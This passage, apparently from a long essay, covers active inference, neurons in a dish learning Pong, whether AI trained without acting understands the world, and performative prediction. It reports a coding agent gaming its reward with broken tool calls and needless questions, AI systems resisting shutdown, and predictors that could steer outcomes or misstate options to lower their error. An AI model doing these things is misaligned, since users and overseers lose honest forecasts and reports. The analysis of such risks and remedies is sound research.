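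The neurons developed their preferences for one signal or the other over 100 sessions. In a similar experiment published in 2015, Isomura and colleagues added a drug that blocks a receptor many neurons need for learning, and the preferences did not develop. This suggests that the cells had learned to separate the signals, rather than just becoming more responsive with repeated stimulation.

The neurons could not influence their stimulation, even while they were learning. If they inferred the signals, they are a counterexample to the no-spectator reading. But they may not have inferred anything. Neurons tend to strengthen their connections with other neurons that are active at the same time, and this alone could sort the electrodes into two groups. A sceptic might say that the dish contains correlations but no perception. Proponents of active inference can hardly make this objection, though,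 because Isomura and colleagues, including Friston, present the result as evidence for the free energy principle.

The task was also much simpler than perceiving a room full of objects, because the neurons only had to separate two signals that switched on and off. Neurons that can do this without acting might still need a body to learn about depth or solidity.

### Cultured neurons that played a game

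In 2022, Brett Kagan of the Melbourne company Cortical Labs and his colleagues, again including Friston, gave neurons control of the paddle in a simplified version of the video game Pong. They grew roughly 800,000 human or mouse neurons on an array of electrodes. Pulses to one region of the culture indicated where the ball was, and activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down.

When the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received a short, regular burst of stimulation. When it missed, they received four seconds of irregular stimulation at random places. The researchers reasoned from the free energy principle that neurons would change their activity to avoid input they could not predict, and that the only way to avoid it was to hit the ball.

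In 20-minute sessions, the cultures kept the ball in play longer after the first five minutes than during them, though they still missed often. The control conditions showed no such learning. Further tests, in which the researchers withheld the stimulation after hits and misses, indicated that this feedback was important.

The improvement could have a different explanation from the one Kagan and colleagues give. Irregular stimulation may disrupt the pattern of activity that led to a miss, while a hit leaves the pattern intact, so successful patterns last longer. In simulations published in 2017, Lana Sinapayen and colleagues showed that a network could learn behaviour that stopped its stimulation without having a model of what it was avoiding. A common rule that changes connections based on the timing of neurons' firing was enough.

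The published criticism has mostly been about language. Kagan and colleagues wrote in their title that the neurons "exhibit sentience", and Fuat Balcı and a large group of other scientists objected in 2023 that the results did not justify such terms. Kagan and colleagues answered that they had defined sentience narrowly, as responding to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. The dispute has little bearing on whether the neurons learned anything. Because the definition does not require conscious experience, the study is not evidence about what consciousness needs.

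The researchers judged the cultures by how well they hit the ball, which is the more important limitation for deciding whether perceiving requires acting. A culture that could track the ball perfectly but had no paddle would have scored nothing. The experiment therefore shows that neurons in a dish can learn to control something, but it doesn't show whether control improved their information about the ball.

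The replay method from the motion-induced blindness experiment could settle that. Researchers could record all the stimulation that one culture receives while it plays and deliver it to a second culture that controls nothing. They could then compare how well each culture's activity distinguishes the ball's possible positions. If the two did equally well, playing would have taught the first culture to move the paddle without improving its perception of the ball. If the first did better, action would have helped it learn to perceive, although the second might still catch up with more stimulation.

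## Do AI models trained without acting lack something that action supplies?

A culture of neurons that received a recording of another culture's game of Pong would get the same stimulation without ever controlling the paddle. Language models learn much of what they know in a similar way, by being trained to predict the next word in text that people wrote. Much of that text describes what people did and what happened as a result. If understanding a world requires acting in it, models that have learned only this way should be missing something.

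### The argument against passive AI

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, argue that they are. Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston are among the authors. Their argument has four premises:

1. An organism's generative model has to capture and control the sensory consequences of its actions, because its life depends on them.
2. The organism can therefore intervene in the world, and its interventions constantly test the model.
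3. This testing is essential to the development of genuine understanding.
4. Generative AI systems learn passive models, which they do not test in this way.

If all four are true, generative AI systems do not genuinely understand the world.

The first premise is plausible for animals, but a model that is good enough for acting need not be accurate, and can contain very little about the world. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, describe a nematode worm with fewer than 400 neurons. Most of its neural activity reflects a largely preset repertoire of movements, such as going forward, reversing and turning. They call this a minimal model, and accept that it need not represent the worm's surroundings faithfully.

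The fourth premise depends on what "passive" means. *Grounded world models* defines training as passive when somebody other than the learner selects the data. By this definition, a system that reads the records of a thousand experiments learns passively, even though the records are full of interventions made by others.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, and "understanding" covers several things. In *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025), Pezzulo, Parr and Friston ask whether a book about carpentry could enable an AI to know how to make a chair, which is a question about causal knowledge. They also ask whether a model generates its own meaning or borrows it from the people who wrote its training data, and they say that current models have no intentions, or purposes. A system might lack causal knowledge, meaning or purposes without lacking the other two.

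Pezzulo, Parr and Friston concede that, given enough varied data, "agency may be unnecessary", because the data could include every relevant contingency. They doubt that this would work in practice. A system that learns only from human data may never get beyond what humans know, and one trained without exposure to real-world noise and ambiguity may cope badly with them.

### Models that now learn by acting

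The fourth premise no longer describes the leading models. After training a model to predict text, developers now train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that passes a test, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. People use these models as agents that run code, search the web and respond to what they find.

This makes the argument harder to test. The abilities of leading models don't establish that passive prediction is enough for understanding, since some of those abilities may come from reinforcement learning, or that action is essential, since reinforcement learning builds on a model that has already learned a great deal from text. Chai and Railton (2026) say that agency can give AI systems capacities that passive systems lack. This is surely true of some capacities, such as fixing a program after seeing it fail, but it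 leaves open whether acting also gives a system a better model of the world.

*Beyond mimicry*, a review of attempts to evaluate intelligence in AI, reports that systems trained through interaction with an environment often develop more robust and transferable abilities than those trained only on fixed datasets. But systems that interact also tend to receive different data. A fair test would use replay, as with the neurons, to give a passive network the same data as an active one, including a record of the active network's actions.

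Direct evidence of this kind from 2025 and 2026 is thin. *Grounded world models* (July 2026) says it is unclear whether mainly passive training will run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learners may arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space. This is much more cautious than the claim in *Generating meaning* that testing a model by acting is essential.

### Causal knowledge

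Suppose 80 per cent of patients who take a pill recover, compared with 40 per cent of those who don't. The pill may work, or it may do nothing and the patients who take it may be the ones with mild cases, who recover more often anyway. If half of all cases are mild, both explanations fit the records equally well, however many records there are. A doctor can find out which is true by tossing a coin to decide who gets the pill. If the pill works, the gap will remain, and if it does nothing, about 60 per cent of each group will recover.

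The argument against passive AI is right that observation alone may not reveal causes. But the learner does not have to be the one who intervenes. If a doctor tosses a coin to decide which patients get a pill, a student who reads the results learns as much about the pill as the doctor did, provided the records show that the pill was assigned by coin toss.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system could learn from records of past experiments how to do a new one, as well as what the past ones found. Their simulated world had five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them in each round. An agent could set each variable in turn and see what else changed. It then had to make a particular variable as high as possible.

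In training, the agent learned only to imitate an expert that tested every variable and then used the results. D never affected E in the training records, even indirectly, but in the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E. The agent had to discover this through its own experiments, and it still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched simpler rules, such as relying on correlations or repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far.

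A second experiment used ten variables, but only five mattered in any round, and a cue showed the agent which five. The agent learned to test each relevant variable once and ignore the rest, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. It could apply strategies for causal experiments to new cases when its prompt contained a few examples with explanations and reasoning.

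These results count against the view that only an agent that has experimented can learn how to experiment. However, the training records contained the expert's interventions, and the agent had to intervene during the test because watching was not enough to reveal the new links. Lampinen and colleagues accept that passive learning has inherent limits, but they found that a system can still learn a method passively and use it later.

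In 2025, researchers at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 to predict missing parts of internet videos, using more than a million hours of footage. They then trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms, which showed how the arms had moved and what happened next. Given a picture of the desired result, the model could plan how real arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, although it had no data from those robots. The model had not moved anything during training, but the robot recordings seem to have been important, since video of a moving arm does not include the commands that moved it.

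*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* explains that a system that has only watched videos may predict events that a robot cannot bring about, or that it could bring about in several ways. Google DeepMind's Genie learns from videos without any record of commands. It infers a set of hidden "actions" that would account for the changes between frames, and can then generate different futures for different actions. These actions must still be matched to the commands of an actual machine. A robot's own attempts could provide the data for this, but so could a record of someone else operating the same type of robot.

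Another result from 2025 is less encouraging for passive learning. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately. When they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity or any other sensible law. A system can therefore predict well without having found the causes of what it predicts. But lack of action may not be the reason, because Newton couldn't move the planets either, and relied heavily on other people's observations. A defender of the argument could reply that Newton had a lifetime of experience moving other objects, for example by dropping and throwing them. To find out whether that matters, someone would have to give a network similar experience and repeat the test.

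Choosing one's own experiments makes learning faster. Suppose one of a pipe's 1,024 sections leaks, and testing a joint shows whether the leak is upstream or downstream of it. An engineer who chooses which joints to test can halve the possibilities each time and find the leak in ten tests. If someone else picks the joints at random, she will need about 1,500 tests on average. But an apprentice can also learn where the leak is by reading her notes on the ten tests she chose.

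The apprentice can't learn from the records about a leak in a different pipe that nobody has tested. This example best supports Pezzulo, Parr and Friston's worry that human data impose a ceiling. But the ceiling applies to the evidence, and people have not drawn every conclusion that the existing evidence supports. When new evidence is needed, a system that only predicts could still identify the most informative experiment for people to run and learn from the result, though it would then depend on their action.

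### Meaning and grounding

Some critics argue that a model could contain a great deal of information about causes without understanding what its words mean. *Grounded world models* gives the example of asking a robot to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile. People usually handle things that break before they learn the word "fragile", so they can connect the word to something they already know. Pezzulo and his co-authors think it is backwards to train a language model on words first and add images and movements later, as developers do when they build robots on top of one.

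Most adults understand "radioactive" without having handled anything radioactive, so people don't need direct experience of everything they can talk about. Someone who thinks action is necessary would reply that they learned the word through other words, and that some words must be learned another way, or none would connect to the world. This is a good argument that language alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the learner has to act. Video of cups breaking, or readings from a pressure sensor in someone else's glove, would also give the learner information that doesn't come from language.

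*ISEED*, a paper on humanoid robots, notes that developers design the knowledge in current robot models to work in many different bodies, which partly separates it from the conditions in which the models acquired it. The paper suggests that this may limit how well the knowledge connects to physical and social life. That may be true, but people also transfer knowledge between conditions. Someone who puts on thick gloves still knows that a cup is fragile, even though she has to relearn how hard to grip it.

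Some knowledge is specific to a particular body. Whether an animal can reach a branch depends on the length of its arms as well as on the branch, and the animal learns this largely by reaching. Acting seems to be a very good way to learn such things, but it is not the only way, since an observer could work out the same fact from measurements of the arm and the branch.

An animal's brain also contains structure that it did not learn by acting. *Grounded world models* describes grid cells, which help an animal keep track of where it is. These cells and related circuits seem to be partly organised before the animal has explored anything, and movement then aligns them with its surroundings. The preset part presumably comes from evolution, and so from the successes and failures of the animal's ancestors. If an animal can inherit part of its model from ancestors that acted, it is harder to insist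 that a machine could never inherit a model from people who have acted in the world.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, set a stricter standard for meaning, which no amount of sensor data could meet. They argue that a correlation between a system's states and the world does not make those states mean anything *to the system*. Sugar, by contrast, matters to a bacterium because the bacterium will die without food. An artificial system's states could have meaning in this sense only if the system were the source of its own needs, values and goals.

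If they are right, a program could forecast storms perfectly and still find nothing meaningful in them, though its forecasts would mean a great deal to the sailors who read them. This lack of meaning would be a real difference between the program and an animal, but not a fault in the program's model of the weather. The objection now concerns whether a system has anything at stake in the world, rather than how it learns about the world.

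### Purposes

Animals have needs before they have learned anything. Hunger, cold and fatigue provide signals of success and failure, whereas AI systems usually get their goals from their designers.

A system may be able to acquire something like a goal without acting. LawZero, a nonprofit Yoshua Bengio founded, warns in *Goals Without Authors* that learning to imitate human text can itself make a model somewhat goal-directed, because many of the people who wrote it were expressing goals. Humans generally don't want to die, for example, and LawZero says researchers have observed AI systems resisting shutdown.

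Modelling a goal is different from having one, as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting anyone dead. The distinction is less reassuring when a model can run code or send emails while it continues a story about someone with a dangerous goal, because it may act as that character would. If it does, training on records of other people's purposeful actions will have been enough to produce goal-directed behaviour, whether or not the goal is really the model's.

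A system can learn by acting without generating its own purposes. Wen points out in *The Missing Reward* (2025) that reinforcement learning still depends on people to design the rewards. Wen imagines an automated laboratory assistant told to finish a test efficiently. When the mixture unexpectedly turns acidic, the reward for speed leads the assistant to pour in a concentrated base, which could splash corrosive liquid or damage the sample. Engineers could add a penalty for spills, but they would also have to anticipate every other possible accident.

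Wen proposes using active inference and making spill avoidance one of the agent's prior preferences, which gives it a reason to measure the acidity first. This may well produce a more careful assistant. But someone other than the agent still has to specify that spills are bad, whether as a preference or as a reward, just as Çatal and colleagues had to drive their simulated car up the hill to show it where to go.

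Purposes could improve a model by determining what is worth modelling. Kiverstein and colleagues emphasise how hard it is for a machine to find what is relevant among everything it knows. An animal's needs narrow the search, but a question from someone else can do the same. A sailor who asks for the chance of a storm in the harbour on Sunday gives a forecasting program a good indication of what to calculate, and the program needs no stake in the outcome. Bengio and colleagues' proposal for a scientist AI relies on the same division, with people supplying the questions and the system supplying the probabilities.

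### What would make an AI system an agent?

The philosopher Nicholas Shea grants that AI agents act for purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, which are merely links in a causal chain. But in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (November 2026), Shea argues that these purposes come from outside, whereas living things have their own. On this account, an AI system that pursues a goal its designers never intended still lacks a purpose of its own. Shea doesn't think that only biological organisms could ever have one. AI systems show tiny hints of moving in that direction, though people could choose to keep developing them as tools.

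This distinction may matter a great deal for the ethical treatment of AI systems, but it does not directly affect how well they model the world. It also offers limited reassurance about safety, because a system with no purpose of its own can still steer towards a target, as a guided missile does.

Earlier in the year, in *Representation and Agency*, Shea argued that agents also need some coherence among their goals. Someone at a buffet may want both to eat a lot and to impress her friends. If she puts her appetite first one minute and her reputation the next, she may achieve neither. Shea treats mechanisms for balancing goals as one dimension of agency, alongside mechanisms for working out how to achieve them. A forecaster needs a different kind of coherence. Her probabilities for rain and no rain must add up to one, which requires no balancing of goals.

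Kiverstein and colleagues require *autonomy* and *adaptivity* as well as coherent goals. A system is autonomous if its processes keep one another going and would break down without each other, as in a living cell. It is adaptive if it can change its relation to its surroundings before they threaten its survival. Few machines maintain themselves like this, so Kiverstein and colleagues consider whether self-sustaining patterns of movement and sensation, somewhat like habits, could serve as a substitute in robots.

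They then use this idea to distinguish two kinds of active inference. A pair of swinging pendulums, or a steam-engine governor, engages only in "mere" active inference, because it can be described as inferring but cannot actively change its relation to its surroundings. In "adaptive" active inference, a system selects actions that minimise expected free energy. They cite a simulated bacterium that learned to navigate by its chemical surroundings in this way. The distinction is useful, but applying it requires evidence that a system really selects its actions, since even a storm lamp can look as if it minimises expected free energy. And a simulated bacterium has no body that breaks down when it fails to find food. Kiverstein and colleagues accept that the theory needs outside ideas to explain meaning.

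*Agency as a functional kind* (Davoody Beni, 2026) proposes that a system is an agent if it can model what would happen if it acted in different ways. This makes a kind of world model necessary for agency, but the model has to be about the system's own actions, so an astronomer's model of a distant galaxy would not qualify. The criterion may be too generous, since a chess program that predicted the result of every available move would meet it even if it then chose a move at random.

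Other proposals separate agency and intelligence further. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats agency as independent of intelligence and rates it by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how long it persists with a goal. It proposes measuring and controlling agency through a model's internal representations. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes intervening on systems to distinguish those that only appear to have goals from those that store and stabilise information about goals. Such tests address the safety question more directly than asking whether a system learned by acting, because training with or without action might produce goals.

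The most detailed proposal from within active inference comes from Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, in *Active Inference* (2026). They require an agent's actions to come from its beliefs and desires, to follow rationally from its model of the world, and to be explainable by tracing them back to these internal states. They measure agency by *empowerment*, the most information that an agent's choice of action could carry about what it will observe next. If an agent can choose between two actions and each leads to a different observation, its empowerment is 1 bit.

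They demonstrate it in another two-arm maze with a cue. This one has cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, and the agent cannot leave an arm once it enters.

| Situation | Actions with distinguishable results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the cue | 2 | 1 bit |
| After reading the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits |
| Trapped in an arm | 1 | 0 bits |

Before the agent reads the cue, going left and going right count as one action, because each has an even chance of leading to cheese or a shock. Reading the cue lets the agent distinguish their results, so its empowerment rises.

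The increase comes entirely from what the agent has learned. If someone had told it where the cheese was, its empowerment would have been 1.585 bits from the start. The measure therefore depends on the quality of a system's model and the range of things it can do, but not on what it is trying to do. An agent gets the same score whether it wants the cheese, the shock or nothing. Wilson and colleagues consider a version that takes preferences into account, but an agent that loves cheese would always score zero on it, because its preference leaves it only one choice at each step.

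They have not yet measured the empowerment of a language model. A program that never observes anything affected by its forecasts would have zero empowerment, however good its model was. A chatbot would score higher, even if its developers had trained it only to predict text, because what it writes affects the reply it receives. In *Bridging Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit concluded that language models lacked a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the effects, but otherwise fitted the active inference framework. Measuring empowerment could show how far such a loop had closed, but not whether the chatbot chose its words for their effect on the reply.

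## When would a predictor change the world to make itself right?

A chatbot's answers affect what its users write next, and some of that writing becomes training data for later models. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) conclude that a language model is an incomplete active inference agent. It has a generative model of text, and they compare its training, which reduces prediction error, to perception. Its outputs are its active states. People publish these outputs on web pages, carry out the plans in them, pass them to other software and pick up ideas from them, which changes the world that later text describes.

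What language models lacked in 2023 was a quick way to perceive those changes. An animal senses the results of its movements at once, whereas developers trained a new base model perhaps once a year, and the effects of the old model's outputs mostly did not reach the new one's training. Kulveit and his co-authors expected this loop to close in three ways:

1. Developers train the next model on text that the last one wrote, for instance because it is on the web and nobody filters it out.
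2. Developers fine-tune a model on its conversations with users.
3. A model updates continuously from its own outputs and users' responses.

The loop gets tighter down the list. Less time passes between an output and the training that reflects it, successive models share more of their weights, and more of the data comes from the model's own interactions.

They predict that tighter loops will make models more aware of themselves, much as someone watching dozens of security cameras could find herself on the screens by waving. They also predict that models will develop a drive to change the world to match their predictions. On their account, this drive would come purely from minimising prediction error, without anyone trying to make the model more like an agent.

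### Which loops have closed?

The first loop exists wherever developers train on web pages without removing text that earlier models wrote. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) analyses a more direct version in "self-evolving" language models, where each update can change the training data for the next.

The code editor Cursor has loops of the second kind that come close to the third. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on interactions with real users and produces a new version every five hours. For Tab, a model that suggests the next piece of code, Cursor has reported taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. One new version of Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the last, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the gain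 came mainly from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

A daily.dev summary of Cursor's work reports that Composer's edits survived 2.28 per cent more often after this kind of training, and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Composer also learned to game the reward by producing broken tool calls to avoid penalties and asking unnecessary questions to put off edits.

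So a feedback loop through real users can teach a deployed model to choose outputs for their effect on its score. But Composer's training rewarded it for users' reactions, and reinforcement learning is meant to find whatever raises the reward. The prediction in *Predictive Minds* is more surprising because it concerns systems whose only objective is to predict well.

### A forecast that causes shortages

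Suppose a website announces every Monday the chance that a town's petrol stations will run dry that week. Drivers who see a high number fill their tanks early, which makes a shortage more likely. If the site announces a probability of *p*, the actual probability is

q = 0.2 + 0.7p.

The site's error each week is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a shortage and 0 otherwise. The expected error is

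(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the site's inaccuracy. The second is the unpredictability of the shortage, which is greatest when *q* is one half. Variational free energy similarly splits into divergence and surprisal.

One program only revises its beliefs. It announces 20 per cent, finds shortages in 34 per cent of weeks, then announces 34 per cent and finds shortages in 44 per cent. It eventually settles at 66.7 per cent, where the announcement is correct and the expected error is 0.222. Another program picks the announcement with the lowest expected error, taking into account the announcement's effect on shortages. It announces 100 per cent, the stations run dry in 90 per cent of weeks, and its expected error is 0.10.

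| Announcement | Actual chance | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The two programs use the same score, and they could have the same knowledge. The first might know the formula for *q* and work out 66.7 per cent immediately. They differ in what they hold fixed when they consider a slightly different announcement. If a program treats *q* as fixed, the slope of its expected error is 2(p − q), which is zero at 66.7 per cent. If it lets *q* change with *p*, the slope is

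2(p − q) + 0.7(1 − 2p).

At 66.7 per cent this comes to −0.23, so announcing a higher number lowers the error. The 0.7 measures how far the announcement moves the world, as dy/da does in the equation for the shivering body. Without this extra term, the program would still influence the town, but nothing would push it to use that influence.

Announcing 0 also scores better than the honest forecast. A program that followed the second slope downhill from any announcement below 37.5 per cent would end up at 0, and the town would have far fewer shortages, although the score does not reward preventing them.

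Squared error is a *proper* score, so an honest forecast does best on average if the forecast cannot affect the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most research on scoring makes that assumption, and McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. Switching to surprisal, which is also a proper score, doesn't help much. Surprisal penalises false certainty more heavily, so the second program would stop at 96 per cent. The chance of a shortage would be 87 per cent, and the average surprisal would be 0.45 instead of 0.64.

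### Retraining is not steering

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a customer may default charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that results from its use would produce the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data its own use would produce. The petrol site is stable at 66.7 per cent and optimal at 100.

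The stable and optimal forecasts are closer together when the forecast has less influence on the outcome. In the paper's example of a biased coin, suppose the chance of heads is 60 per cent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. The stable forecast is then 62.5 per cent. The optimal forecast is 66.7 per cent, which makes the actual chance 63.3 per cent.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error function has a suitable shape. This is a problem for the prediction in *Predictive Minds*, because the first of its three loops is repeated retraining. Each model fits data that the previous one influenced, and the process never compares the world the model caused with others it could have caused. The petrol site would stay at 66.7 per cent indefinitely, although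 it could more than halve its error by announcing 100.

Kulveit and his co-authors could reply that the world has still moved towards the model. That's true, since many more shortages occur than if the site had kept announcing 0. Similarly, a phrase that a chatbot overuses may spread to people's own writing, and the next model will learn it from that writing. But this process stops once model and world agree, so it doesn't push the model towards making the world more predictable.

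A forecaster without that drive can still do a lot of harm. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each turn out to be correct after readers had reacted. With their formula, a program that keeps retraining drifts to 10 per cent if it starts below 60 and to 90 per cent if it starts above, so the bank's survival may depend on the program's first guess.

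A program could also choose among the correct forecasts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a scientist AI, warns that even a purely predictive system might be free to pick which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. If it picked the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, it would avoid 60 per cent, where that error is 0.24. The error is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 per cent, so this rule would not favour either, although the difference would matter to the bank's customers.

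### How training comes to reward the effect

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system will change its own data to improve its score. The paper calls an incentive to do this *revealed* if the training method would lead the system to act on it, and *hidden* if it would not.

In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero in the next round. If the second number normally has a variance of 1, the program can add about 0.25 to its error now to avoid an error of 1 in that round.

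Ordinary gradient descent almost never led the program to do this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often did learn to predict more than 0.5, even though the error function had not changed. Copies that happened to do so had lower errors later, so the training kept and copied them.

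A similar pattern appeared in a simulated news service, where showing people an article made them more interested in its topic, and people who disliked what they saw visited less. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more change only above 60 per cent accuracy, so a system may have to predict fairly well before it can exploit its influence.

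The incentive can also arise without selection among copies. In another test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the reward in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round raises it more. A program that learns only from immediate rewards should defect. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move, the program cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to cooperate in rounds when it was also being rewarded for having cooperated before, so it overestimated the value of cooperating.

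These are toy problems, but selecting among copies is common practice. Suppose a developer builds several petrol programs using only past data, releases each in a different town, and after a month keeps the one with the lowest error. She may well end up with one that announces 100 per cent, even though she meant to reward only accuracy. Customers who subscribe to whichever forecaster has the best record select in the same way. Kulveit and his co-authors' prediction is most plausible when something outside the training run compares predictors by how their forecasts turned out.

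### Does a readable output make a predictor active?

A forecast that someone reads is an active state in the free energy principle's technical sense. The petrol site's two programs are equally active in that sense, but only one of them chooses its announcement for the effect it will have.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that agency rests on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and that each is a matter of degree. An affordance is something a system can do. A readable output gives a program an affordance, but not a goal.

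A predictor can become more accurate by influencing what it predicts, even when nothing is optimising its predictions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two. The first box always held a dollar. The second held three dollars if an "AI" had predicted that the person would take only the second box, and nothing otherwise. No AI made these predictions, which the researchers had fixed in advance so that one group always got "one box" and the other always got "two boxes".

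Over five rounds, the predictions' accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because people in the second group increasingly took both boxes. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation for much of the change is that these people kept finding the second box empty and learned to take the dollar. Either way, the predictions became more accurate by changing what people did, although no system had selected the predictions for that effect.

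A tester can tell influence from steering by changing how the world responds while keeping the honest answer the same. Suppose a second town has petrol shortages in two thirds of weeks, whatever the site announces. An honest program with an accurate model of both towns will announce 66.7 per cent in each. A program that chooses its announcements for their effects will announce 66.7 per cent in the second town and 100 per cent in the first. The tester does not need to look inside the program, but does need to know how each town responds.

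### Keeping the effect out

If training can accidentally reward influence, one remedy is to change the score. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate the world in a model of yes-or-no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some score can make the best forecast as close to honest as one likes. But such scores make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others, and no proper score can give the same guarantee for three or more outcomes. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the same researchers found that the forecasts with the best expected squared error were an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

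Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner between separate copies of its environment, so that any change a learner made would benefit a different one. This worked well in their small tests, although the unwanted behaviour still appeared up to 20 per cent of the time with ten learners and very frequent selection. It did not work well in the news simulation.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for the scientist AI, called consequence-invariant training. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and no part of training may favour one version over another because of what its forecasts cause. The rule also forbids developers from choosing between versions by their accuracy after release. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose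 at the World Cup and then throws the game to be right.

The predictor may still answer questions about its own influence. If someone asks how likely a shortage is when the site announces 50 per cent, it should output 55 per cent. Separate software then looks for an announcement that equals the probability it would produce, which is 66.7 per cent for the petrol site. If several qualify, as with the bank run, the software selects one by explicit rules. The whole system is then selecting an output for its effects, but people can inspect the rules it uses.

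This removes the most direct route to steering, but Bengio and colleagues accept that their formal version of the rule has limits. In their example, a marker steps left or right, partly depending on the predictor's forecast. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat left and right as mirror images, so it cannot guide the marker to a chosen spot on the right. It could still guide the marker to the middle, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they do not analyse. They also say that the rule is hard to check from a predictor's behaviour. And a rule about training cannot stop customers from favouring whichever predictor's forecasts come true most often.

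Even an honest predictor may have no correct forecast to announce. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing what people did. As *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts, three later scholars replied that at least one forecast will match its own result if the result changes continuously with the forecast. But the result often changes abruptly. Suppose doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is above 50 per cent, and treatment cuts the real risk from 70 per cent to 20. Any forecast above 50 leads to a risk of 20, and any forecast of 50 or below leads to a risk of 70, so no forecast is correct.

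Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, show that a random mixture of models can always be stable, even where no single model is. Here, the program could announce 51 per cent to a random 40 per cent of patients and 49 per cent to the rest. Half of all patients would then fall ill, so the forecasts would be about right on average, but no patient would learn that her own risk was 20 or 70 per cent. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, similarly concludes that social events can always be predicted accurately, but that the predictions are often undesirable. Farina and Perdomo's method finds a stable mixture with far fewer model releases than earlier methods, but the number still grows with the number of parameters, which makes the method impractical for anything as large as a language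 model.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that the purpose of a medical forecast is often to prevent what it predicts. The doctor needs a pair of conditional forecasts, such as a 70 per cent risk without treatment and 20 per cent with it. These are correct whatever she decides, but they give the predictor a new way to influence her decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that a predictor can do this by being dishonest about some of the options.

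Suppose treatment A cures 60 per cent of patients and treatment B cures 5 per cent. A program forecasts the cure rate of each for a doctor, who will use only one treatment and so can check only that forecast. Forecasting the true cure rate gives an expected squared error of 0.24 for A and 0.05 for B. A program that chose its forecasts to minimise its error could forecast that A cures nobody, so that the doctor would give B.

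*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making predictors compete, so that one gains only what another loses. Pushing the doctor towards B would then help every predictor equally, so the liar would gain nothing by it. If a rival told the truth about A and the doctor believed the rival, the liar's expected error would be 0.60 and the rival's 0.24. But this requires a rival that knows how well A works, and the most capable predictor may not have one.
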